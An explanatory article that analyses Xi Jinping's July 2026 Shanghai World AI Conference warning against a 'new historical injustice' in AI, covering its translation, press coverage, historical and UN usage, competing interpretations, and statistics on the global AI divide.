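# Xi Jinping's warning of a "new historical injustice" in AI: its meaning, China's proposals and the prospects of prevention

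## What did Xi say in Shanghai?

On the morning of 17 July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, gave the keynote address at the ninth World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual trade fair and policy forum in Shanghai. In the 20-minute speech, which was about how the world should govern AI, he said that countries must help the developing world build up its own abilities and must "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI". The phrase was in headlines by that afternoon, though often with slightly different wording.

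Some of the vocabulary around the phrase comes from development policy. The Global South is a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. China counts itself among them, which others dispute. Johanna Costigan, an editor at a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, called that claim "increasingly strained" in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech. The AI divide is the gap between countries in their ability to use, adapt and build AI, and in what they gain from it. Access alone does not close this gap. A country whose citizens all have a foreign chatbot on their phones is still behind if nobody there can adapt it to the local languages. Capacity building means helping a country gain the skills, institutions and infrastructure to use and develop a technology itself.

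### The conference

Xi had never attended WAIC in person before. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked leader, gave the keynote in the two previous years, as Lim and Lim (2026) noted in *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum*. Ma, Feng and Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping calls for ‘openness’, opposes ‘one country’ rule in AI*, took the change of speaker as a signal that AI had become a cornerstone of China's geopolitical strategy as well as a technical priority. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies observed in the DigiChina collection that Xi's richest remarks on AI had until then come in study sessions of the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies, and that outsiders only ever saw summaries of those. The complete text of this speech is available in Chinese and in official English, so anyone can check a claim about what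 he said.

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, Hun Manet and Anutin Charnvirakul, also spoke at the opening. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had sent only a video message to the previous year's conference, spoke too, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security*. Chinese state media counted more than 1,100 companies and 1,400 guests, according to the Associated Press report *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026). The Next Web's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (2026) notes that the big American technology firms mostly stayed away.

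The day before, on 16 July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. That evening, Xi and his wife, Peng Liyuan, gave a banquet for the foreign guests.

### Four questions and four points

Xi (2026) opened his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, by recalling the workshop at Dartmouth, in New Hampshire, where young scholars first proposed the concept of artificial intelligence seventy years ago. He then presented AI as a successor to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, each of which, he said, had enabled "a giant leap in economic and social development". He didn't mention that any of those leaps had left countries behind, which is a little odd given what he said later.

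Xi next posed four questions that he said humanity must answer. He asked how people should get along with machines that think, how they can stay secure when algorithms take part in decisions, and how governance can keep up with the ethical problems that technology raises. The fourth question was "How to realize AI for all when the divide keeps widening?" A more literal translation published by the newsletter Sinocism, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System* (2026), has "When the divide keeps widening, how is inclusive benefit to be achieved?" In both versions, Xi assumed that the divide is growing. He gave no figure for it and at this point did not say which divide he meant.

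His answer came as four points, which the official English calls "observations". (The Chinese word, 意见, is closer to "views" or "suggestions".)

The first was openness. Xi described AI as a new engine of economic growth that is moving from the digital world into the physical one, and he wanted countries to encourage open source, collaboration and sharing. Open source means publishing AI models so that others can download and run them. Reuters reported, in a story carried by AsiaOne as *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026), that Xi urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. This is slightly inaccurate, because in the Chinese the opportunity is AI as a whole, and encouraging open source is one of several things that countries should do with it.

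Xi's second topic was security and human control. He said AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it that way. In the same paragraph he objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, which many readers took as criticism of American limits on technology exports. Specialists found the safety language newer. Near the end of the speech Xi spoke of measures "to forestall loss of control", and Arcesati wrote in the DigiChina collection that she knew of no earlier mention by him of that risk for AI in particular. But she doubted that he meant what Western AI safety researchers usually mean by it, a superintelligent system that escapes its makers.

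Xi's third point was the diversity of civilisations. He said that AI should not erode the differences between the world's cultures, and that values common to all humanity should shape the values of AI. Costigan remarked that policymakers in Washington tend to dismiss such lines, but that Xi was not addressing them. As a test of his sincerity, she cited Taiwan, which wants to depend less on Chinese models and data and is building its own language model on Taiwanese government data, the languages of its ethnic minorities and traditional Chinese characters. It's hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

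Xi's fourth point was about global governance. He called AI an asset that "encapsulates humanity's collective wisdom" and asked countries to recognise the important role of the United Nations and to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, so that a framework with broad consensus could take shape soon. He gave the warning in the last sentence of this point.

After the warning, Xi turned to China. He put the country's core "smart economy" industries at at least 1 trillion yuan, about $147.5 billion at the rate KrASIA used. He presented China as a provider of "international public goods" in AI. His examples were initiatives, plans, a UN resolution and WAICO itself; none was a Chinese model. He then made new pledges to developing countries, including training places, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system. He did not return to the injustice, and the word occurs only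 once in the speech.

### The warning itself

The Chinese reads:

> 避免在人工智能领域造成新的历史不公

A literal translation of Xi's phrase is "avoid causing new historical unfairness in the field of artificial intelligence". The official English, "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI", is a fair rendering, but it differs in tone. People avoid doing something themselves, whereas they can also prevent what others may do or what may happen anyway, so the Chinese for "avoid" fits a duty shared by everyone present better than an accusation. The noun 不公 covers both "unfairness" and "injustice", but "injustice" is the stronger word in English because somebody usually commits it. The verb 造成, "to cause", does suggest that people rather than fate would be responsible. "New" implies earlier cases, though Xi did not describe any.

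In the same sentence as the warning, Xi called for "extensive international cooperation" and for helping "Global South countries with capacity building to bridge the AI and digital divides". The phrase "AI and digital divides" translates a single compound, 数智鸿沟, roughly the "digital-and-intelligence divide". Promoting sustainable development comes next, and the warning comes last. In the English, the word "to" makes bridging the divides, promoting development and preventing injustice the purposes of capacity building. The Chinese has no such word, only five parallel phrases separated by commas, and the reader has to infer the connection. The English reading is surely the natural one, but the translation states more firmly than the original that capacity building would prevent the injustice.

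In this sentence, Xi also answered his opening question of how AI could serve all while the divide keeps widening. He identified the divide as the one the Global South faces and asked other countries to help close it. On the most straightforward reading, the injustice is what would result if they didn't help and the divide stayed open.

That reading is partly an inference, because Xi left out most of what would make the warning definite. He named no culprit. He came closest in his second point, where he complained of an unnamed government that puts its own security above that of others, but he did not connect that complaint with the injustice. He named no victim either, although the countries of the Global South are the obvious candidates because they are to receive the help. He also did not say how wide a divide would have to be, or how long it would have to last, to count as an injustice,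 so an observer in 2030 or 2040 could not use the speech to decide whether the injustice had come about.

Chinese officials probably considered the warning important, judging by how they handled it. The first English summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) by the state news agency Xinhua, appeared on the government's website at 11:47 that morning. It paraphrased nearly all of the speech and quoted only one full sentence, the one with the warning. The official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), shortened the fourth point but kept the warning. The foreign guests don't seem to have taken it up. Nobody mentions injustice in Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) of their remarks. Anutin came closest when he said that emerging economies must contribute to AI's future and not merely consume technology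 from elsewhere.

### What reporters added

The early summary and the full official English text, which Xinhua issued at 17:40 as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), both use "injustice" in the singular and without an article, as a condition rather than a countable wrong. Much of the foreign press used the plural, including Reuters and the South China Morning Post, which ran the headline *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026). The plural is not a mistranslation, since Chinese nouns don't mark number. But it suggests a series of separate wrongs, each with someone to blame, and it appeared inside quotation marks as if Xi had chosen it.

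A larger addition is the cause of the injustice. Reuters reported that Xi warned of injustices "from unequal access to the technology", but that phrase is outside the quotation marks in its report and is Reuters' own explanation. It's a reasonable guess at his meaning, but a narrow one. Xi talked about capacity, which includes being able to build and adapt AI, and the word "access" occurs only once in the official English, in a reference to electricity. The difference matters for policy because cheap access to somebody else's models would fix unequal access but might do little for a country's capacity.

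As the gloss spread, news outlets changed it further. *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (Semafor, 2026) reported Xi as warning that the injustices "were emerging" from unequal access, although he had spoken of something to avoid, not something already under way. The Next Web added that neglect of poorer nations hardens a technology gap into injustice, an attractive interpretation that Xi did not spell out. The Associated Press dropped "new", which had hinted at earlier cases. The German broadcaster DW made the largest error. Its article *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) correctly reports the speech as a call for help to developing countries, but a picture caption says Xi wants to avoid China suffering the injustices, when the speech presents China throughout as a giver of help.

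### The politics of the day

Hours before Xi spoke, on the evening of 16 July in Washington, President Donald Trump accused China on national television of interfering in the 2020 US election. In his *Address to the Nation on Election Security*, Trump (2026) also announced the release of classified documents about Chinese acquisition of American voter records. US intelligence agencies had concluded that China did not try to influence the result, according to Axios' *Trump alleges vast conspiracy to commit and cover up election fraud* (2026). PolitiFact found that China did obtain voter registration records, but that this does not prove interference. China rejected the accusation, according to Ali and Rahn (2026) in *Donald Trump accuses China of meddling in US elections*.

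Xi's speech was not a reply to Trump, although the timing made for a striking contrast on the front pages. His appearance had been public knowledge for days, and he mentioned neither Trump nor the election. Relations were also not simply hostile that month. Trump had visited Beijing in mid-May, and the two governments were preparing the first official AI talks of his administration.

Most Western outlets nevertheless presented the speech as part of that rivalry. Reuters wrote that Xi was pitching China as leader of a "new global AI order". Xi himself spoke of a governance "system", but the word "order" did have a Chinese source, since a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster had written of building "another order" a day earlier. The Associated Press story ran under headlines with opposite emphases. The website of the American broadcaster PBS used a headline in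 which Xi "chides U.S. for its curbs on tech sharing", while Fortune titled the story *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026).

Asian coverage put more emphasis on fairness. The Straits Times led with equitable access and the South China Morning Post with the injustices, while *Head-of-state diplomacy shines at WAIC, fostering ties and advancing global governance consensus* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, focused on Xi's meetings that day with Anutin, Hun Manet and Guterres. Six days after the speech, the Singapore broadcaster CNA published *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026), whose headline continues with the question "What does he mean". The analysts CNA consulted looked for the answer in China's own past.

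## What does "historical injustice" refer to?

The analysts CNA consulted traced Xi's warning to a long-standing narrative in China about what happens to a country that falls behind in a technological revolution. In outline, Britain industrialised from the late eighteenth century, other Western countries and Japan followed, and China under the Qing dynasty did not. Foreign powers with steamships and better guns then defeated China in a series of wars, beginning with the First Opium War of 1839 to 1842, and made it sign treaties that opened its ports on their terms and took some of its territory. People in China call these the "unequal treaties", and call the years from the First Opium War to the founding of the People's Republic in 1949 the "century of humiliation". The usual moral is the saying 落后就要挨打, roughly "those who fall behind get beaten".

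Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has explicitly applied this story to AI. On 25 September 2026 he discussed the rivalry between the United States and China with Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who now heads the Asia Society in New York. *What the West misses when it judges China’s dogged AI pursuit* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Balakrishnan said China had missed the industrial revolution, had gone through more than a century of humiliation as a result, and had "absolutely no intention of missing it again". He said China was asking only for a level playing field and access to technology.

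He added that he was "projecting into China's motivations", so his remarks are evidence of how a well-informed neighbour sees Beijing but only weak evidence of what Xi thinks. He also dated the missed chance loosely, to a century and a half ago, which would be the 1870s, about thirty years after the first of the unequal treaties.

Balakrishnan called missing the industrial revolution a "strategic mistake", which places the responsibility on China itself. Stronger countries wronged China when they later used their lead to dictate terms, not by industrialising first. The domestic narrative therefore explains well why a Chinese leader would fear a technology gap, but less well why he would call the gap itself an injustice.

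Xi gave a different account of the same past on 5 September 2024, when he addressed African leaders in Beijing. In *Joining Hands to Advance Modernization*, Xi (2024) said that modernisation was every country's right but that the Western approach to it had "inflicted immense sufferings on developing countries". Since the Second World War, he said, the nations of the Third World, "represented by China and Africa countries", had been trying to "redress the historical injustices of the modernization process". This account mentions no Chinese mistake and presents China as one of the victims of Western modernisation. Xi didn't list the injustices in either Beijing or Shanghai, but the Beijing passage suggests a plausible reading of "new" in the later speech, that industrialisation produced the old injustices and AI could produce the next ones.

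Xi has mostly told his own party that China needs to catch up in AI. On 25 April 2025 he told the Politburo that China must "face disparities head-on", master advanced chips and basic software, and win superiority in AI, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). That fits CNA's account, although Xinhua's summary contains nothing about humiliation or the nineteenth century.

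The last paragraph of the 2025 summary closely resembles the fourth point of the Shanghai speech. In it, Xi called for broad international cooperation on AI, for helping countries of the Global South build technological capabilities, and for China to help heal the global "intelligence rift". He also wanted governments to coordinate their strategies, rules and standards and to agree on a global framework soon. He repeated all of these points in July 2026, in a slightly different order. The warning about injustice is not in the 2025 summary. Xi or his speechwriters seem to have added it to an existing text for an audience that included foreign leaders.

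### A phrase about Africa

Those leaders' diplomats would have known the phrase from the United Nations, where Chinese officials had been using "historical injustice" to describe Africa's lack of a permanent seat on the Security Council. Five countries, including China, hold permanent seats and can veto the Council's decisions. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule when the UN's founders drew up that arrangement in 1945.

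African governments use the phrase at least as much as China does. At a UN Security Council debate on 16 July 2024, Algeria and Sierra Leone both spoke of the "historical injustice" done to Africa over Council membership, according to Security Council Report's *August 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). UN negotiators on Council reform had also used the phrase, in a text proposing 21 to 27 seats. In August 2024, President Julius Maada Bio of Sierra Leone chaired a debate with the phrase in its title, and China's ambassador spoke at it, according to the heading of *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2024).

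Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, had said that any reform should "redress historical injustices" against Africa, according to Zhou's *China says UN Security Council should give smaller nations a greater say*. Fu returned to the theme in October 2024 and linked it to colonial rule, according to Xinhua's *China urges efforts to redress historical injustice done to Africa* (2024). In May 2026, just before the Shanghai conference, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs again called for addressing the injustice Africa faced. The same month, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, who chairs the African Union Commission, said that Africa wanted a permanent seat to correct an injustice, not as special treatment, according to ENA's *AU Chairperson Calls for End to "Historical Injustice"* (2026).

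In Youssouf's distinction, a country that asks for the correction of an injustice, rather than for special treatment, is claiming something others owe it, not a favour they may decline. Xi also used the word "injustice", which makes AI assistance sound more like an obligation, though he did not say who would owe what.

The Chinese government also broadened its use of the phrase over about a year and a half. A text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in February 2025 still tied it to Africa and the Security Council, but the same paragraph objected that a few countries were taking the benefits of development. The ministry's *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), dated 1 September, set out Xi's plan for reforming international institutions and applied "redressing historical injustice" to the Global South as a whole. The same paragraph separately listed AI among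 the new fields that lacked adequate governance. Xi later connected the two complaints in Shanghai.

All the earlier uses of the phrase refer to a past wrong that somebody ought to put right, but in Shanghai Xi used it to warn of one that hasn't happened yet. This makes the warning easier for governments to agree with, since none of them has to admit to anything, and much harder to check.

### A game for the rich

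Before Xi spoke of injustice in AI, he and Premier Li Qiang had made a similar point with a different metaphor. At the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro on 18 November 2024, Xi said AI should benefit everyone and not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy", according to the official text published by the Beijing Municipal Government (2024). As in the later warning, Xi described an undesirable outcome without saying who would cause it.

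Li was more pointed in his WAIC keynote on 26 July 2025, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies (Sobhan, 2025, *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*). Parwaz Radio's *China’s Premier takes aim at AI ‘Monopoly’ as US effort quickens* gives a fuller version of the remark, taken from a Bloomberg story. Li first observed that key resources and capabilities were already concentrated in a few countries and firms. He then named a cause that lies in the actions of governments and companies, saying the exclusive game would follow "if we engage in technological monopoly, controls and restrictions".

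Xi named no country, but Dawn took him to mean Washington's efforts to hold back Chinese AI, and that reading is hard to doubt. In the same speech he acknowledged that a shortage of semiconductors was a major bottleneck, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China.

Some of Li's vocabulary has since appeared in accounts of Xi's speech. The Next Web used "monopolise" in its headline, and the commentator Warwick Powell wrote that Xi had rejected technological monopolies that could replicate historical injustices. Xi didn't use the word. He came closest when he said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", but he said this to introduce WAICO, several paragraphs after the warning.

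### Prediction, accusation or bid for leadership

The warning can be read in three ways, which differ in whether anyone has to be at fault. A poor country in 2040 might have no AI industry and pay foreign firms for every use of the technology. This could be because it started out poor and spent its money on clinics and roads, because other countries could have helped at little cost but didn't bother, or because it tried to buy chips and was refused. The inequality is the same in each case, but only the refusal is plainly a wrong that one country did to another. The failure to help is harder to judge because people disagree about whether justice requires rich countries to help poor ones or whether such help is only generosity.

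Read as a prediction, Xi's warning is that a gap in technology will become a gap in wealth and power that lasts for generations. Most of the sentence supports this reading, since he mentioned the injustice after capacity building and the digital divide, and he had already said that the divide keeps widening. CNA's historical explanation also supports it, because the lesson of the missed industrial revolution is that countries that fall behind take a century to catch up. Chinese institutions have circulated the idea in economic terms. Fudan University's *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* includes warnings of "a new form of technological dependency and industrial stratification", meaning that some countries would do the lucrative work and others would be left with the rest.

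The prediction comes true if the gap persists and AI is part of the reason. Whether earlier technologies had this effect is a question for economic history. But Xi could have forecast a lasting gap with the word "inequality", and he chose "injustice", which also implies a wrong. The appeal for help partly explains what that wrong would be. If other countries can prevent the outcome and don't, one can blame them for standing by, provided one accepts that they had a duty to act.

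The accusation that some countries are deliberately keeping others out requires a good deal more: an excluder, an act of exclusion and a country that suffers from it. The best evidence is Li's sentence of 2025, together with Xi's complaint in Shanghai about governments that overstretch national security. In an October 2024 text on relations with Africa, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already listed opposition to "high fences" and "decoupling", its usual terms for American technology restrictions, next to redressing the injustices Africa had suffered. Powell's *What Does Xi Jinping’s Landmark AI Speech Mean for the Global South?* goes furthest, contrasting an equitable digital order with "techno-colonialism".

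The accusation is a shaky interpretation of Xi's sentence, though, because he never tied the injustice to his complaint about national security. China has the loudest grievance about American chip restrictions, but the countries Xi wanted to protect are mostly short of money, electricity and engineers, and still would be if every restriction ended tomorrow. If exclusion is an injustice, the charge would also apply to any limits Beijing puts on access to Chinese open models. Rebecca Arcesati noted in the DigiChina collection that, according to media reports, Beijing might limit access to some of them.

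Many Western reporters treated the warning as a bid for leadership. Reuters called the speech Xi's clearest statement yet of China's ambition to shape global AI governance, and Semafor said he was vowing to challenge American dominance with open models. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told KrASIA that Beijing saw a chance to look like the more stable partner for emerging countries amid uncertainty over American export controls on Anthropic's Claude models.

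In the speech, Xi described WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South" and then turned immediately to what China would provide. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium China, wrote in the DigiChina collection that the popularity of Chinese open models gave China a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on its technology. She saw WAICO as a way to steer the Global South towards that technology, but she would not believe the effort was making real progress until a broader range of countries joined.

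A bid for leadership can work if the audience finds the danger credible and China's offer attractive, even without a lasting gap or a guilty party. This reading concerns Xi's motive, so it is compatible with the others. He could sincerely expect a lasting gap and also see an advantage in being the one to warn of it. The prediction, with its implied duty to help, fits the wording best, and the leadership motive fits the setting, a conference in Shanghai one day after the founding of a Shanghai-based organisation. The accusation is certainly Chinese policy, but Xi's sentence is weak evidence for it. The vagueness probably suited Xi, because a Southeast Asian prime minister can applaud a warning about inequality without appearing to take sides against the United States.

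A country that relied entirely on Chinese models and chips might be better off than one with no AI, but it would still be buying the technology from abroad on the supplier's terms. If Schaefer is right about dependence, that is a large part of what Xi warned about.

### Is China still a developing country?

China is now one of the two leading AI powers, and many people find it odd to hear its president speak for those left behind. Johanna Costigan thought China's growing economic power increasingly strained its claim to belong to the developing world. She also thought the documents published around the conference were unlikely to persuade anyone that China would put equality ahead of its own political preferences, but she still saw some value in the offer. Most countries have no frontier AI lab, so their leaders have more reason than Washington's to listen to a promise of protection against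 exclusion.

Xue Gong of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore noted in the school's *One Label, Two Languages and Three Fronts* (2026) that India has not included China in its "Voice of the Global South" summits. China is the largest single government lender to low- and middle-income countries, and developing countries owe it more than a quarter of their external debt. Developing countries have also opened a growing number of trade investigations into Chinese goods. In Gong's view, most of them use the language of solidarity selectively, accepting it when it comes with infrastructure or market access, while Beijing uses it to turn material power into legitimacy.

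China maintains that its success doesn't end its membership of the Global South. At the Rio summit in 2024 Xi said that China "will always be a member of the Global South", according to LINE Today. A government white paper on global governance repeated this on 17 June 2026, a month before the Shanghai speech, and called China a "natural member" of the group. China bases its claim on history and political alignment. It too suffered at the hands of foreign powers, and it took part in the Bandung Conference of 1955, where newly independent Asian and African states first met as a bloc. The foreign ministry's concept paper also calls China "the biggest developing country". Beijing made one practical concession in 2025, when it renounced the special treatment that the World Trade Organization allows developing countries, though it still calls itself a developing country.

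This is hard to refute as a statement about identity, because there is no agreed test for who belongs to the Global South, but it is less convincing as a statement about power. Balakrishnan's account of a country that only wants a level playing field met the same doubt. According to Garekar, Rudd replied that China was itself building its success on an "unlevel playing field" of state investment and exports. Balakrishnan countered that China would keep its scientific edge and fierce domestic competition even without subsidies. Rudd accepted that both were at work but said the subsidies still produced overcapacity, which was causing a political backlash in America and Europe.

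The charge of false victimhood applies less to the Shanghai speech than to Chinese diplomacy in general. In his 2024 speech to African leaders, Xi counted China among the victims, but in Shanghai in 2026 he presented it as a "responsible major country" with help to give. That role invites a different objection, that a country with the power to prevent an injustice usually also has the power to commit one.

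Some developing countries already deal with China on that basis. Brazil has imposed anti-dumping duties and is raising its tariffs on Chinese electric cars, according to RSIS. Indonesia made the Chinese companies that mine its nickel also invest in local downstream industries.

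## How large is the gap in AI between rich and poor countries?

No single figure can show whether the divide "keeps widening", as Xi says. People need electricity and an internet connection to use AI, and a country that wants to build it also needs chips, money and engineers. The gap is modest in some respects and enormous in others. About 29% of working-age people in the richer Global North now use generative AI, compared with 16% in the Global South. But American companies received 83% of the world's private investment in AI in 2025, and Africa has fewer data centres than India.

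### Electricity and the internet

Nearly half the world lacks the basics for using AI, according to Digital Watch's *Global AI adoption rises quickly but benefits remain unequal*, which summarises a 2025 Microsoft report. The most basic is electricity, which the World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists first among the weaknesses that hold adoption back. The usual statistic, the share of people with access to electricity, understates the problem for AI because it counts any household that can light a room, while a data centre needs steady power around the clock.

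Data centres will also need much more electricity. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency thinks their worldwide consumption could rise from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030. Yao leads a research team at Fudan University in Shanghai, which published the report for the conference where Xi spoke. A country with frequent blackouts can still use chatbots that run on machines abroad, but it will struggle to host such machines itself, especially as their demand for electricity grows.

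The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet (ITU, 2026). That is 76% of humanity, up from 74% a year earlier. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries.

ITU says digital divides are narrowing, which is probably true of basic access because rich countries have few people left to connect. But its published figures are a poor guide to how fast the gap is narrowing. Yao cites an ITU figure of 27% for internet use in low-income countries in 2023. The 2025 edition gave 23%, according to Giga, a UN project that connects schools to the internet, and the new edition gives 32%. Internet use in these countries almost certainly did not fall by four percentage points and then rise by nine. ITU revises its estimates for earlier years when better data arrive, so comparing headline figures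 from different editions can produce a false trend.

These percentages also don't distinguish slow, expensive connections from fast, cheap ones. 5G mobile networks reach 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. This gap has grown slightly from a year earlier, when the figures were 84% and 4%, according to CADE's *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion*. The gap in mobile data use has narrowed. Subscribers in rich countries used nearly eight times as much as those in poor countries in the 2025 edition, and about six times as much in 2026 (20 gigabytes a month against 3.4). The 5G gap matters less for typing questions to a chatbot, which takes little data, than for video or for running a business on AI.

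Cost is still a serious barrier in the poorest countries. The UN's target is for a basic mobile data package to cost no more than 2% of average income. Landlocked developing countries and small island states met it as groups for the first time in 2026, but the median price in the countries the UN classes as least developed is still 6.1% of average income.

### Compute, investment and models

Compute, the specialised chips and data centres that AI runs on, is much less evenly spread than internet access. In June 2026 the online directory Data Center Map listed 4,438 data centres in the United States, 296 in India and 260 in all of Africa, according to *分化的南方* ("The Divided South"), another Fudan report for the July conference (Cai and Guan, 2026).

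A count of data centres can mislead because a site with a few racks of office servers counts the same as a campus full of AI chips. The directory lists about 369 data centres in China and around 500 each in Germany and Britain, yet nobody believes that China has less computing power for AI than Germany. The American total is also uncertain. Elsewhere in their report, Cai and Guan cite a figure of more than 5,400 from Stanford University's *AI Index*, an annual statistical survey of the field.

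Yao uses a different measure, the TOP500 list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. In November 2025, North America, Europe and Asia had 484 of the 500, and South America, Africa and Oceania together had the other 16. These continental totals don't really compare rich countries with poor ones, because Asia includes both Japan and Bangladesh. The list also omits many of the commercial clusters that train AI models, because owners enter their machines voluntarily.

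Neither count shows a trend, but the world's AI compute has grown rapidly since 2022, according to Stanford's index. The absolute gap almost has to widen as a result, even if poorer countries keep the same share. Some of these countries are buying chips in large numbers. India's national AI programme has deployed more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, though a single large American site can hold several times as many.

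The main gap in private AI investment is between the United States and everyone else. Stanford counted $344.7 billion of such investment worldwide in 2025. American companies received $285.9 billion, Chinese companies $12.4 billion and British companies $5.9 billion. That leaves about $40 billion for all other countries, including Japan, Israel and the rest of Europe, so the Global South excluding China could have received only a small share of the total.

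The count covers only private money, so it leaves out state programmes, which are common outside the United States. India has budgeted about $1.25 billion over five years, and Brazil plans to invest 23 billion reais, about $4 billion, over roughly four. The Chinese figure must also understate what China spends on AI. But the Indian and Brazilian plans together come to less than a week of American private investment at the 2025 rate, so adding public money would not narrow the gap much for those countries.

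Stanford's count of "notable" AI models gives the most lopsided result. In 2024, American institutions released 40 of them, Chinese institutions 15 and European ones three. In 2025 the United States and China again made most of them, and the next five producers (South Korea, Canada, France, Hong Kong and Britain) released fewer than ten in total. The count depends on a judgment of what is notable, and would probably exclude a small Swahili model that helps nurses in Tanzania. It is accurate enough for frontier models, the most capable at a given time, and their distribution among countries has hardly changed in two years.

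The size of this gap depends heavily on whether China is counted as part of the Global South, as Beijing says it should be. If it is, the South produced about a quarter of the notable models in 2024 and has a frontier industry of its own. Without China, it produced almost none. Figures on models and investment in "the South" can therefore be nearly meaningless unless it is clear whether they include China.

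Poorer countries have a better chance of taking part in open-source software. According to the Stanford figures that Cai and Guan cite, programmers outside the United States and Europe now contribute more to AI projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, than Europeans do, and nearly as much as Americans. The gap is closing here, although this group also includes programmers in Japan and China.

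### Skilled people and languages

Many engineers from poor countries build AI elsewhere. Yao cites unnamed studies showing that about a third of each year's computer science graduates from African universities eventually leave to work in developed economies. The figure is plausible but hard to check, and it covers computer scientists in general, not AI specialists. Yao also cites the MacroPolo think tank's tracker of leading AI researchers, which shows that more of them now stay in their home countries but that the United States still has by far the largest concentration.

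Some countries in the Global South are catching up in AI talent. In 2024, hiring for AI jobs grew by about 33% in India and about 31% in Brazil, the two fastest rates in Stanford's sample. India, which used to lose more AI workers than it gained, is starting to attract them. In the United Arab Emirates, the concentration of AI talent more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, the largest rise of any country. However, growth rates look more impressive when countries start from a low base, and an engineer who moves to Dubai may well have left another developing country. The skills gap is probably closing for countries with money or a large home market, while others continue to train people who then move abroad.

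Even a free chatbot is less useful to someone whose language it handles badly. Stanford found that leading models work substantially better in English than in most other languages, and better in standard languages than in regional dialects. The main reason is that developers train models mostly on English text, and most of the world's languages have too little digital writing to train a good model.

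Yao adds a less obvious disadvantage, which the report calls the "token divide". A language model breaks text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, and companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token. Developers designed the common methods of splitting text mainly around English, where a word is often a single token. A word in Thai, Swahili or Amharic may break into several tokens, sometimes more than a dozen. If a sentence takes three times as many tokens in Amharic as in English, an Ethiopian firm pays three times as much to process it, usually from a much smaller budget. Yao gives no measured price difference for any language, so the size of this disadvantage is less clear than how it arises.

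AI's performance gap is closing for the larger Asian languages, and people seem to be using AI more as a result. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that 12 of the 15 markets where AI use grew fastest in early 2026 were in Asia. Microsoft attributed this partly to better performance in local languages, along with digital infrastructure, national strategies and consumers' enthusiasm. But South Korea and Japan, which are among the fastest growing, are rich countries whose languages have plenty of digital text, so their progress is weak evidence about languages with little of it, such as Amharic.

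### Who uses AI?

The most detailed figures on AI use come from Microsoft, which sells AI. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in 147 economies who used a generative AI product in a given period. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*. Its second-quarter figures come from IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Microsoft's September report. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

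| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap has widened each time in percentage points, while the ratio has barely changed. The first row covers half a year and the others a quarter each, so the increase between the first two rows is less reliable than the smaller one after it.

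Most AI users live in the Global South because most people do. In the second quarter, 18.8% of working-age people worldwide used AI. Given the averages for the North and South, this implies that about four-fifths of working-age people and two-thirds of AI users live in the South. A typical person in a rich country is still much more likely to use AI.

Microsoft bases its estimates on usage data from its own products, adjusted to represent whole populations. The adjustments presumably matter most where people rely on phones and rarely use Microsoft products, as in much of Africa. Other estimates can differ widely. Stanford's index, as cited by Cai and Guan, puts the Emirates at 54% and Singapore at 61%, while Microsoft puts the Emirates at 73.3% and Singapore at 64.3% in the second quarter. Timing may explain some of the difference, but a discrepancy of nearly 20 points for the Emirates, a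 small, well-connected country, suggests caution about the precision of figures for other countries.

A count of users also doesn't show what they do with the technology. Someone who asks for a birthday poem counts the same as a programmer who works with AI all day. Nor does a country need an AI industry to have a high rate of use. The United States makes most of the leading models but ranks 21st in use, at 33.0%, less than half the Emirati rate.

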